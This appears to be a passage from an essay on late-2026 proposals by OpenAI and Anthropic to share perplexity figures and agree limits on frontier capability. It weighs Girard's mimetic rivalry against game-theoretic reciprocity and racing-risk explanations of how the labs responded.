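In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure on which companies could base such an agreement. A language model first learns to predict text, and its perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions remain. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, which is 3 bits in Shannon's measure. Pachocki published OpenAI's results and suggested that companies should not go below agreed levels of perplexity until they could understand and monitor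 their models well enough. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki admits that the figures let competitors see OpenAI's position more clearly, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the wider case on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which companies could loosen as safety methods improve. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and think every leading laboratory should be willing to commit to the same. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities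 for pacing the frontier*, "responding in kind", and offered to work on shared measures.

Here one rival imitated another's act of openness. Reputation may have helped, since the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had publicly thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic did. Girard was mostly concerned with rivalry over things that only one person can have, whereas two companies can both be open. A game theorist would call Kaplan's answer reciprocity, a common way for players to build trust, so the exchange fits both the mimetic and the game-theoretic accounts.

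Publishing the figures also carries a risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because teams that know they are nearly level have more reason to skimp on safety. The worry about comparison in First Things suggests a similar risk. Publication is therefore safer if a limit follows.

A limit on perplexity alone would be weak. Kaplan points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, and that a limit would push companies to do more of it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open models of the same perplexity have improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open models overall. If this also holds for the leading companies' closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that signed it and then spent heavily on reinforcement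 learning would look like mimetic rivals who had found a new object, but companies that cared only about profit would do the same.

A limit would also have to bind enough of the rivals. If A and B pause while a third company races, they still face the risk of disaster and also lose the prize, so they have little reason to commit until the third joins. Refusing for that reason would not be evidence of a copied desire.

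So far, payoffs and beliefs about rivals explain everything in this record that copied desire would explain, and with fewer assumptions. Imitation may still affect how much the rivals mind losing, but showing this would require a refusal that payoffs can't explain. To test for one, someone would have to offer the companies a limit that covers every way of making AI more capable, that each company can verify, and that leaves all of them better off by their own estimates. If they refused because the limit would leave them level with their rivals, that would be the strongest evidence for Girard's theory.
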